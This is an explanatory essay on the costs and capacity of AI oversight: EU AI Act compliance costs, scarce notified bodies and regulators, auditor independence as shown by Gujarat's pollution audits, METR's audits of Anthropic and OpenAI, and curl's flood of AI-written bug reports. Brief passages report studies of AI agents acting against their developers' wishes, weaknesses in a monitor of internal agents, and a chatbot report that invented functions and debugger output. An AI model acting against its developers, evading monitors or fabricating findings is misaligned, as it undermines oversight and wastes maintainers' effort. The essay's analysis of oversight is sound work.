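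One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A developer that follows an official EU standard can presume that it meets the matching requirement, so it doesn't have to interpret the requirement itself. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked for standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

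*Making digital regulation work*, published on the OECD's AI policy site before the amendments, estimates that an organisation needs 6 to 12 months to implement one standard. At that pace, a standard published after June 2027 would leave developers of the listed uses too little time to implement it.

Postponing the rules saves developers money, but people who apply for jobs or loans in the meantime go without the protection. Some will wait much longer, because a developer that sells the first unit of a system before the rules start can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

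### What the 2021 study estimated

Most of the cost figures in this debate come from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues' *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), written for the Commission before the Act took its final form. They listed the tasks that each requirement would create and estimated the hours and purchases involved, using the example of an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop.

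| Requirement | Estimated cost per system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of the development cost. Nearly two-thirds of it goes on human oversight and on making sure the system is robust and accurate, so most of it is not paperwork. Renda and colleagues expected the total to fall by about 36% by 2025, to roughly €19,000, because developers already do some of the work and would get faster at the rest.

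The quality management system, the set of procedures and records a company uses to control how it designs, tests and changes its products, costs far more. Renda and colleagues estimated that a company without such a system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and take a single product through its conformity assessment. Upkeep would add €71,400 a year, most of it the wages of one full-time employee. A company that already had a system would pay €117,750 to €174,800 upfront to upgrade it and assess the product.

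To estimate the cost for smaller companies, they divided it into a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of employees:

first-year cost = fixed cost + variable cost × employees / 100

For a company without a quality management system, the fixed cost is €167,100 to €235,625 and the variable cost is €97,300 to €165,825.

| Employees | First-year cost | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000 to €252,000 | €17,700 to €25,200 |
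| 50 | €216,000 to €319,000 | €4,300 to €6,400 |
| 100 | €264,000 to €401,000 | €2,600 to €4,000 |

A company with a tenth of the staff would still pay about two-thirds as much. This result depends heavily on the assumption that half of most set-up and audit costs are fixed. The starting figures for a 100-person company also came largely from one expert.

The estimates leave out legal advice, for which the researchers found rates of €250 to €1,600 an hour. A hundred hours of advice would add €25,000 to €160,000. The estimates also leave out the income a company loses while it waits for approval.

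However, the estimates include outside audits that the final Act does not require for most of the listed uses. Without those audits and the notified body's review, the upfront cost for a company with no quality management system falls by about a third, to between €125,000 and €225,000.

### How the figures were quoted

Mueller (2021) predicted in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. He wrote the report for the Center for Data Innovation, part of what Tech Monitor calls a pro-industry US think tank.

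CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the 2021 study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had misused its numbers. It said that he had probably applied the 17% to all AI investment, although the study assumed that only about 10% of systems would be high-risk, and that he had ignored the work that companies already do. The study's projections for the EU add up to about €4.4 billion for 2021 to 2025, including conformity assessments, which is a seventh of Mueller's figure.

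CEPS was less persuasive about small companies. The press release for Mueller's report, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, put the cost at up to €400,000 for a typical small or medium-sized company that "deploys" a high-risk system. CEPS suspected that he had added the highest set-up cost to a year's upkeep. But Renda and colleagues had done the same sum and reached €401,450 for a company with 100 employees. The €400,000 figure is a fair upper estimate of such a company's first-year cost if it develops a high-risk system and has no quality management system. It is wrong for a company that only uses a high-risk system, because deployers don't need a quality management system.

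The two sides also disagreed about whether to count quality management. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff called including the cost "misleading" because most companies making AI already had such systems. Renda and colleagues expected smaller companies to be less likely to have them. Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?* criticised the Commission's analysis and commented on Mueller's.

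Later publications have often reused these numbers. Intellera (2022), a consultancy that favours regulating AI, based its estimate for small companies on the 2021 study. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), published in March 2026 by the head of the industry group DIGITALEUROPE, repeats in its headline the total from Mueller's estimate five years earlier. Better figures will probably not be available until companies start paying for conformity assessments.

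### The same bill for a small company and a large one

Even if the estimates are too high, a largely fixed cost is a much heavier burden for a small company than for a large one. If compliance costs €200,000 and profit is 10% of turnover, the cost equals a full year's profit for a company with a turnover of €2 million.

| Annual turnover | Cost as a share of turnover | Cost as a share of profit |
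|---|---|---|
| €2 million | 10% | 100% |
| €10 million | 2% | 20% |
| €50 million | 0.4% | 4% |
| €2 billion | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, used the same reasoning to warn that the Act would reduce a small company's profits by 40%. He assumed a cost of about €400,000 and a turnover of €10 million, which he called average for small and medium-sized companies. But €10 million is normally the maximum turnover for a "small" company under EU law, and most companies are well below that. A typical small developer could therefore lose a larger share of its profit than in his example. However, he used the highest estimate for the first year. In later years, the upkeep of €71,400 would take about 7% of the same company's profit.

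A large company can also spread the cost over more sales. If the small developer has 20 customers, it must charge each €10,000 more to recover €200,000. A competitor with 2,000 customers needs only €100 from each and can use the same quality management system for its next product. The small developer may have to absorb the cost or leave the market. Some companies told Renda and colleagues they might avoid regulated AI altogether.

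The fines give a small company a weak financial reason to comply. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small companies it is whichever is lower. A company that turns over €2 million can therefore be fined at most €60,000, which is less than it costs to maintain a quality management system for a year. It has other reasons to comply, since an authority can order its product off the market, customers may ask for proof of compliance, and an injured person may sue under EU product liability law.

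### Relief for small companies

The 2026 amendments extend several concessions for small and medium-sized companies to "small mid-caps", the next size up. In EU law, small and medium-sized companies have fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover or assets.

| Concession | Who can use it | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| A shorter form for technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept | Small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps | Paperwork |
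| Simplified versions of some parts of the quality management system | Small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked companies; previously only the very smallest | Procedures, and possibly some internal checks |
| A quality management system in proportion to the company's size | All developers, particularly smaller ones | Procedures, and possibly some internal checks |
| The lower of the two maximum fines | Small and medium-sized companies, and now small mid-caps | The cost of being caught |

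The shorter form can save only a little. In the 2021 estimates, documentation accounts for 7% to 10% of the upfront cost for a company without a quality management system. If the form halved that work, the company would save between €6,600 and €16,600.

Simplifying the quality management system could save much more, because setting one up accounts for 40% to 50% of the upfront cost. The amount saved will depend on guidelines that the Commission has to write. The European Union insists that simplification must not affect the level of protection, and that every developer must keep the necessary "degree of rigour". On paper, a ten-person company has to test its hiring tool as thoroughly as a large competitor does, though it may need fewer written procedures to show that it has done so.

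The condition about partner and linked companies could exclude some start-ups. A company can count as a partner if another business owns 25% or more of it, although EU law makes exceptions for some investors, including venture capital funds.

Other changes do reduce checking. The amendments narrow the definition of a safety component, so AI that only improves a product's convenience or efficiency is not high-risk unless a failure would endanger people. They also move machinery out of the Act's main system and let the Commission lift requirements that duplicate those in other product laws. These changes help large manufacturers as well as small ones.

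Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels has only gained time. She is largely right about a small company that sells a hiring tool, since it will have to do most of the same checking 16 months later. The change is more substantial for a machinery manufacturer.

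### What happened when the US exempted small companies

The United States faced a similar problem with Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Section 404 requires managers of public companies to assess their controls against accounting errors and fraud, and requires an outside auditor to give an opinion on those controls. Regulators applied it first to companies with at least $75 million of publicly held shares and gave smaller companies more time.

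This let Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compare companies just above the threshold with similar ones just below it. Complying roughly doubled audit fees. It also made reported earnings more conservative, which suggests that managers had less room to inflate their earnings. On balance, the rule reduced the market value of small companies.

In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies below the threshold from the outside auditor's opinion, although their managers must still assess the controls. Later changes exempted many newly listed companies and some with low revenue. Similarly, for most of its listed uses, the AI Act already has developers assess their own systems, and no notified body checks the result.

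The comparison is less useful for judging whether the AI Act's costs are worth paying. Shareholders pay for a Section 404 audit through lower profits and also get much of the benefit, so a fall in the share price is reasonable evidence that the cost was too high for small companies. Most of the benefit of testing a hiring tool goes to job applicants rather than the developer's owners, so the developer's value could fall even if the rule did more good than harm.

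### Whether the costs are modest or prohibitive

One argument that the costs are modest is that they affect few companies. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. Companies that only buy a high-risk system have lighter duties, and many developers already test their products. Renda and colleagues concluded that the costs would not make investments "substantially unprofitable", and they thought small companies could save money by sharing testing and legal advice.

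They supported this conclusion with a comparison to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which they estimated would cost a company with 100 employees between €33,000 and €49,500. But their estimate for a company of that size with no quality management system is at least five times as high, so the comparison gives little reassurance to a new developer.

Those who call the costs prohibitive point out that a small company must pay them before it has earned anything from the product. Intellera supports better regulation but warns that high compliance costs could easily cripple small firms. Bonefeld-Dahl writes that makers of machines and medical devices already struggle with the cost of existing rules, and that there is no evidence of harm to justify tight oversight. Existing product laws do cover many of the same risks, and the amendments partly meet her objection by moving machinery out.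 Medical devices remain in, though the Commission may remove duplicate requirements.

The cost is probably modest for an established company with a quality management system and many customers, but even the lower estimate could exceed a year's profit for a ten-person company with one high-risk product. The smaller company will need outside investment, a larger partner or a buyer willing to pay more. The testing may still be necessary, since a poor hiring tool can reject good applicants no matter how small its developer is.

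### Too few notified bodies

A developer that can afford an outside assessment may still have to wait for one. Renda and colleagues reported in 2021 that suitable notified bodies were in "extremely short supply". Even those that certified medical devices rarely, if ever, directly examined products containing software. They lacked the expertise, could not test software exhaustively and worried about being liable for missed defects. The researchers expected the shortage to raise prices in the early years.

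The EU has had this kind of shortage before. Its Medical Device Regulation took effect in May 2021 and required manufacturers to replace their old certificates, most of them by May 2024. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. An assessment commonly took 13 to 18 months. As at Colorado's crime laboratory, work arrived faster than qualified people could finish it. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device.

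The AI Act's timetable could cause a similar problem. A manufacturer of a new medical device with high-risk AI needs approval under the AI rules from August 2028. If the assessment takes 13 to 18 months, the manufacturer must apply between February and July 2027. But the Commission has until August 2027 to publish guidelines on how the Act fits with other product laws and to decide which duplicate requirements to drop. The manufacturer might therefore have to prepare its application before it knows what to include.

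The amendments are meant to increase the supply of assessors. An organisation can now apply once to become a notified body under both the AI Act and a product law, where the product law provides for this. Existing notified bodies for those products can also assess high-risk AI before they are approved under the AI Act, if earlier checks covered their independence and competence. They must apply for that approval by 28 January 2028.

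It is not entirely clear what happens after that date, because the preamble to the amendments describes the temporary power as lasting 18 months, but the article sets only a deadline for applying. If the power expires, it will do so six months before the rules for regulated products start, and only organisations with full approval could then continue. Whether or not it expires, an existing licence does not give an organisation more staff who understand AI.

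### Authorities with powers but few staff

Most of the listed uses do not require a notified body, so the national authorities are the main independent check. The rules on these authorities have applied since August 2025. Almost a year later, the European Union gave delays in setting up the authorities as one of its reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

The Act requires each member state to give its authorities enough money and enough permanent staff with a deep understanding of AI, but it sets no minimum. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission expected the Act to need 1 to 25 full-time staff per member state, depending on what each country already had, or 27 to 675 across the EU.

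Teams of this size can do very few thorough tests. Stanford's tests of two hospital models took an average of 115 hours each. At that rate, one person working 1,600 hours a year on nothing else could complete about 14 tests, and a team of 25 about 350. The staff also have to answer complaints, advise companies and help run a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies can try out new systems under supervision. Every member state must have access to such a sandbox by August 2027.

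An authority can save time by reading the developer's documents first and testing only the systems that look doubtful. This works only if its staff can recognise a weak test report. Waiting for complaints would take even less time, but New York's regulator received only two complaints in two years.

The amendments move some of the work from national authorities to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The Office now supervises most systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, along with AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. For example, it would supervise a hiring tool that OpenAI built on its own model and sold, but a national authority would still supervise a similar tool that a start-up built on the same model. Small states therefore do not have to supervise the most powerful companies, though they may still be responsible for many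 small developers.

The AI Office is also supposed to have "adequate resources", but the amendments make this subject to the normal EU budget process. The office can recover the full cost of supervision from a company that has broken the rules, but only after proving the violation, so it needs other funding to start an investigation. If a system the office supervises requires an outside assessment before sale, the developer pays the notified body directly.

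The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the EU, shows how fees can fund a much larger body of experts. Renda and colleagues reported that it had 869 employees and a budget of €358 million in 2020, about 86% of it from fees and charges. It also passes money to the national agencies whose experts do much of the scientific work. AI authorities could charge developers similar fees, but a flat fee would add another fixed cost for small companies. The medicines agency uses part of its EU funding to support smaller firms, and AI authorities would probably need to do something similar.

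The UK has concentrated its money on expertise instead of enforcement. In 2023 its government gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. At a hypothetical £100,000 a year per employee, that would pay for 1,000 person-years of work, though some of the money has to cover computing. The top of the Commission's range for all 27 EU countries is 675 staff. The institute studies the most advanced models, largely with the cooperation of their developers, and unlike an EU authority, it cannot order a company to withdraw a hiring tool. However, the EU authority may have nobody able to test the tool.

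Small EU states can make up for some of the expertise they lack by running a regulatory sandbox jointly with other countries and by calling on a panel of independent scientific experts. They may have to pay a fee for the experts' help, and the amendments simplify those fees by setting them at the rate the Commission pays. Luxembourg could therefore hire a specialist for one investigation without employing one all year, though its own staff would still have to decide which systems to investigate.

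## Auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audit

A regulator with too few experts can make companies hire outside auditors, as New York City does for hiring software. The company then pays for the checking, but the auditor has a reason to go easy on a client that could hire someone else next year. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the usual arrangement with one in which plants could not choose their auditor.

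### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit an audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, which had to visit in three different seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's air and wastewater, and send the results to the state regulator.

The rules looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off firms that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A plant that filed no audit risked losing its water and electricity.

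However, the prices were too low to cover a proper audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about $800. Plants reported paying about $480 on average, and both plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. At those prices, some auditors were probably reporting measurements they had never taken.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010.

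| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Fee | Negotiated with the plant, about $480 on average | A flat $900 from a central pool |
| Repeat measurements | Hardly any | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, without warning |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, from $700 for the least accurate quarter of auditors to $1,050 for the most accurate half |

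In the last season of 2010, the colleges also took measurements at some of the plants audited under the old rules, which the auditors did not expect. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. A reading just under the limit avoids a penalty and looks less suspicious than a very low one.

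Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported 15.5% of readings as above the limit, when the true figure was 44.3%. The new rules cut this gap of about 29 percentage points by 23 points, or roughly 80%. Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and these firms reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the reform changed how auditors behaved and did not just attract more honest ones.

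Plants under the new rules also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the others about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Accurate audits reduced pollution because the regulator was willing to act on them, and it was much more likely to act against the worst polluters, which probably explains this pattern. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

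Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant, including extra monitoring, extra work by auditors and new pollution-control equipment. They estimate the benefits at $7,300 but call both figures far from definitive. The rise in the average audit fee accounts for only about $420 of the cost. The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the experiment does not show how companies would react to a levy to fund it. The reform also did not increase participation, and about three in ten plants filed no audit under either set of rules.

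The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so their separate effects can't be measured. The only partial exception is pay for accuracy, which began a year later. Reported pollution at the plants with the new rules jumped at that point, which suggests the bonuses helped, but something else could have changed at the same time.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depended on each other. If auditors earned more but nobody repeated their measurements, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing results. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. This argument is plausible, and it means that anyone who copies only one part of the reform cannot expect the same 80% improvement.

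### Who audits frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, largely decide which auditors to let in and what to show them. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, is one of the main auditors. It is funded by donations and has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. These companies give it access to their models and free tokens, the units in which use is measured and billed. METR therefore has no audit fees to lose, but it cannot do this work without the companies' cooperation.

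Auditors' access to AI companies has grown quickly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a one-month pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that examined the risk of AI agents inside these companies acting against their developers' wishes. In October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still make METR redact some sensitive findings.

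Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's funding meets the financial standard, but operational independence is harder for a team that uses the company's computers, offices and internal tools.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a think tank that works on how such audits should be done. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, announced it in January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he defines frontier AI auditing as checking developers' claims about safety and security and evaluating their systems and practices against relevant standards. AVERI's launch framework proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for these audits.

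AVERI accepts free use of models from frontier developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* reports that at its launch AVERI had raised $7.5 million toward a target of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff for two years. That target works out at about $464,000 per person per year, including any overheads. Most of the checkers in earlier cases, such as a public defender or a rural hospital, could not afford expertise at this price.

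An auditor also has to protect what it learns. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it has spent more on security since. A small auditor that holds a developer's secrets may attract the same attackers as the developer, so part of its security costs will not shrink with its size.

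After auditors find a fault, someone still has to check that the company has fixed it. METR and the non-profit Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which links to its report on the exercise. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. Checking the patches would take another visit and more of the auditors' time.

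### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published its most detailed study of a single developer, examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI helps build better AI, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared safeguards against them.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic supplied free tokens but did not pay METR. The work comes to about 1,100 hours, nearly ten times the average for Stanford's tests of hospital models. At AVERI's planned cost per person, those hours would be worth roughly $250,000, which METR's donors covered.

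METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

| Measure of acceleration | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's combined index of test scores | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
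| The same index under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but said this was very uncertain. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own.

Internal access mattered for these results. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with no lasting change in its rate. That argument fails once the unreleased models are included.

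But readers cannot check most of METR's case. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

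METR could say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow the research. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. This reliance matters more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

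Anthropic's reason is serious, because details of how a leading company trains its models could help competitors move faster and so worsen the problem METR was studying. However, a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing, and an outsider could not tell the difference. The earlier pilot shows that heavy redaction is not inevitable, although it addressed a different question. METR reported then that, apart from the exceptions it noted, the four companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

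Someone else could check the hidden evidence and keep it secret. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get the report at all, but suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

Anthropic also influenced what METR examined. Partway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making its models more capable and making them safe. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there is no sign that Anthropic was suppressing a bad result. But if a regulator had set the scope in advance, the company could not have dropped the check on its own.

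### Whether METR is independent enough

A month before Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff, and Anthropic could take away any authority METR had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would prohibit many of these relationships.

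The November assessment involved another conflict of interest, because Anthropic had offered a job to a member of METR's team, who turned it down. METR disclosed this and had the person's work reviewed by a colleague who had no such conflict. These conflicts will be hard to avoid while the same small group of people is qualified to both build and audit frontier models.

Some evidence suggests that METR can criticise Anthropic despite these ties. In May, METR (2026) wrote that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small, imprecise staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

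These reviews are better evidence of independence than METR's funding is, because the company would presumably have preferred a different result. But they cannot show whether METR has ever softened a criticism to protect its access. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect how much companies let it see in future. Gujarat's auditors had a similar reason to please their clients, though they risked losing fees rather than access.

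Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Bank supervisors have legal authority, while METR is at Anthropic because the company invited it. METR can warn the public, but it cannot fine Anthropic or delay a model. Gujarat's regulator could punish a plant when an auditor found a violation, and that threat probably led the dirtiest plants to cut their pollution.

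### Who could pay for audits

The source of an auditor's money affects its independence, but also its access to the company and the number of experts it can hire.

| Who pays | Independence | Access | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company, directly | Weak if it can switch to a more lenient auditor | Good when the company wants the audit | Good, because it can pay market salaries |
| Philanthropy | No fees to lose, but donors can withdraw | Only what the company allows | Limited by donations |
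| Government | Free of the company's money, but open to political pressure | Can be compulsory | Depends on budgets and public-sector pay |
| A levy on all developers | Good if someone else chooses the auditor and sets the fee | Can be compulsory | Can grow with the industry |
| An insurer | Has a reason to want accurate results on the losses it covers | Can refuse cover without it | Can grow with premiums |

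Philanthropy pays for much of the current work, and some donors fund more than one organisation. Coefficient Giving supports AVERI and is a principal funder of the safety research group FAR.AI, which had more than $30 million in commitments in 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the funders). If one large donor changed its priorities, several organisations could lose funding at once.

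Donors may also have a stake in the results. The Decoder reports that AVERI's funders include employees of AI companies, who Brundage says "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. But many such employees also own shares in the companies AVERI wants audited. Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, works in AI insurance and could benefit commercially if audits became common.

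A government can pay for far more expertise. The UK's initial £100 million for what became its AI Security Institute was more than seven times AVERI's two-year target, even counting each pound as only one dollar. Money alone does not give a government access to a company's internal records, which is one reason the draft SAFE AI Act in the US would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

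The AI Safety Fund is the nearest thing to a levy so far. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, leading developers and philanthropies set it up in 2023 with more than $10 million, partly to support independent evaluations. Like the pool in Gujarat, it doesn't tie a developer's payment to any particular result. But it gives research grants instead of assigning auditors to companies, and developers contribute voluntarily.

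A compulsory levy would not need to be large. Suppose five developers each had to host a team of six auditors, as Anthropic now does. At AVERI's planned cost per person, the 30 auditors would cost about $14 million a year, or $2.8 million per developer, which is small for companies that spend billions on computing. The levy could rise with a company's revenue or computing use to spare small developers.

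Insurers and large customers could require audits without a new law, as both Brundage and The Decoder suggest. An insurer that accepts a lenient audit may have to pay for the accident that follows, so it has a better reason than the developer to want an accurate one. But it has little financial reason to pay for checks on harms that its policy excludes, or on disasters that would cost far more than its maximum payout.

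### Licensing private verifiers

Some proposals would combine private experts with public authority. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield suggested that governments set safety outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and competition would encourage the regulators to find better and cheaper ways to check. Fathom, a non-profit and one of AVERI's donors, promotes a similar idea under the name "independent verification organisations".

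This arrangement would appeal to an authority with few staff because it would only have to supervise a small number of verifiers instead of testing every system itself, and developers would pay for most of the work. The EU's notified bodies already do something similar for the products they assess.

But Gujarat's auditors had licences too, and under the old rules they still hid most violations. The regulator could have struck them off, but it hardly reviewed their reports because it thought them so unreliable. If developers choose between licensed verifiers, they can still look for the most lenient one. The government would have to check some of the verifiers' work, so it would still need a few experts of its own.

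Random assignment would stop developers from shopping around for auditors, but it depends on having enough competent ones. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more wanted to take part than the researchers needed. Striking off one average firm would have reduced the regulator's audit capacity by about 2%, but if only three organisations could audit frontier developers, striking off one would reduce it by a third. A regulator might tolerate poor work to avoid that. With so few candidates, the developer could also guess which auditor it would be assigned.

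Frontier AI auditors are also less interchangeable than Gujarat's audit firms, which all measured the same list of pollutants with standard methods. An organisation that specialises in biological risks may not know how to measure the pace of AI research. The choice of auditor must therefore depend on the subject of the audit, which leaves even fewer candidates.

Rotating auditors often would waste some of their scarce time. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they first have to learn a client's books. Suppose 10 of the 27.5 weeks of staff time in METR's study went on learning how Anthropic works. Using a new team every year would take 30 weeks of learning over three years, compared with 10 for a single team. But a single team would have more time to become friendly with the people it was auditing.

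Paying for accuracy would be harder still. In Gujarat, the colleges repeated most measurements within a couple of weeks, using the same technology at the same place, so a large and regular difference suggested that the auditor had cheated. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, worries that discussion of auditing has advanced faster than the science. METR gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for a single index, so two honest teams could reach very different figures from the same data.

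Two parts of the Gujarat reform, fixed fees paid from a central pool and repeat checks, would still work with very few auditors. The pool could pay a fixed fee even if only one organisation were qualified, and repeat checks would need only one more competent team. Re-examining a fifth of METR's work on Anthropic would take that team about five and a half weeks of staff time, which would cost roughly $50,000 at AVERI's planned rate. Anthropic would have to let the team see the redacted evidence, either voluntarily or because a law required it.

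## Open-source maintainers and machine-checked proofs

Anyone who re-examined METR's work on Anthropic would have to rely on judgement, because no instrument gives the right answer. Software can sometimes be checked mechanically. AI can write a proof about a program, and a much simpler program can then check that proof with almost no effort from the reader. But AI also finds possible bugs much faster than people can assess them, and the work of assessing them falls on the maintainers of open-source projects, who publish their code for anyone to use free of charge.

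### How the curl project checks a bug report

curl is a program and code library that other software uses to transfer data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) that it has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and printers. A serious flaw could affect almost everyone, so the project invites outsiders to report anything suspicious.

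Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, describes what happens to a report:

1. A researcher files it privately on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws. Someone from curl's security team usually replies within an hour.
2. Several members of the team investigate whether the problem is real and whether an attacker could use it. This takes from a few hours to several days.
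3. If it is a vulnerability, the team and the researcher agree on its severity and work out a fix.
4. The team traces which versions contain the flaw and writes a public advisory.
5. It gives the flaw a number in CVE, an international catalogue of vulnerabilities, and publishes the details with the next release.

Most reports never get past the second step, which takes much of the effort. According to Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a problem.

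The table shows how the work has grown, assuming, hypothetically, that each report takes six hours of the team's time in total to assess.

| Period | Reports | Hours of assessment per week |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3 to 4 a week | About 21 |
| May 2026 | About 1 a day | About 42 |
| Busiest days of October 2026 | About 10 a day | About 420, if the rate lasted a week |

In September 2025 the team had seven members. In May, one full-time person could handle the load, and Stenberg was spending almost all his days on it. Handling the October rate would take more than ten people.

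### From invented bugs to too many real ones

At first, the problem was false reports. Stenberg's slides examine one that a chatbot wrote, in which the supposedly faulty function did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the output from the debugging tool was made up. The team still had to look for the function and try to reproduce the crash before it could say the report was false.

The project offered a bounty for confirmed vulnerabilities, which made careless AI-written reports worth sending. Suppose the reward is $500 and such a report has a 1% chance of earning it. Each report is then worth $5 on average to someone who spends a minute on it, while the maintainers may spend hours finding out that it is wrong.

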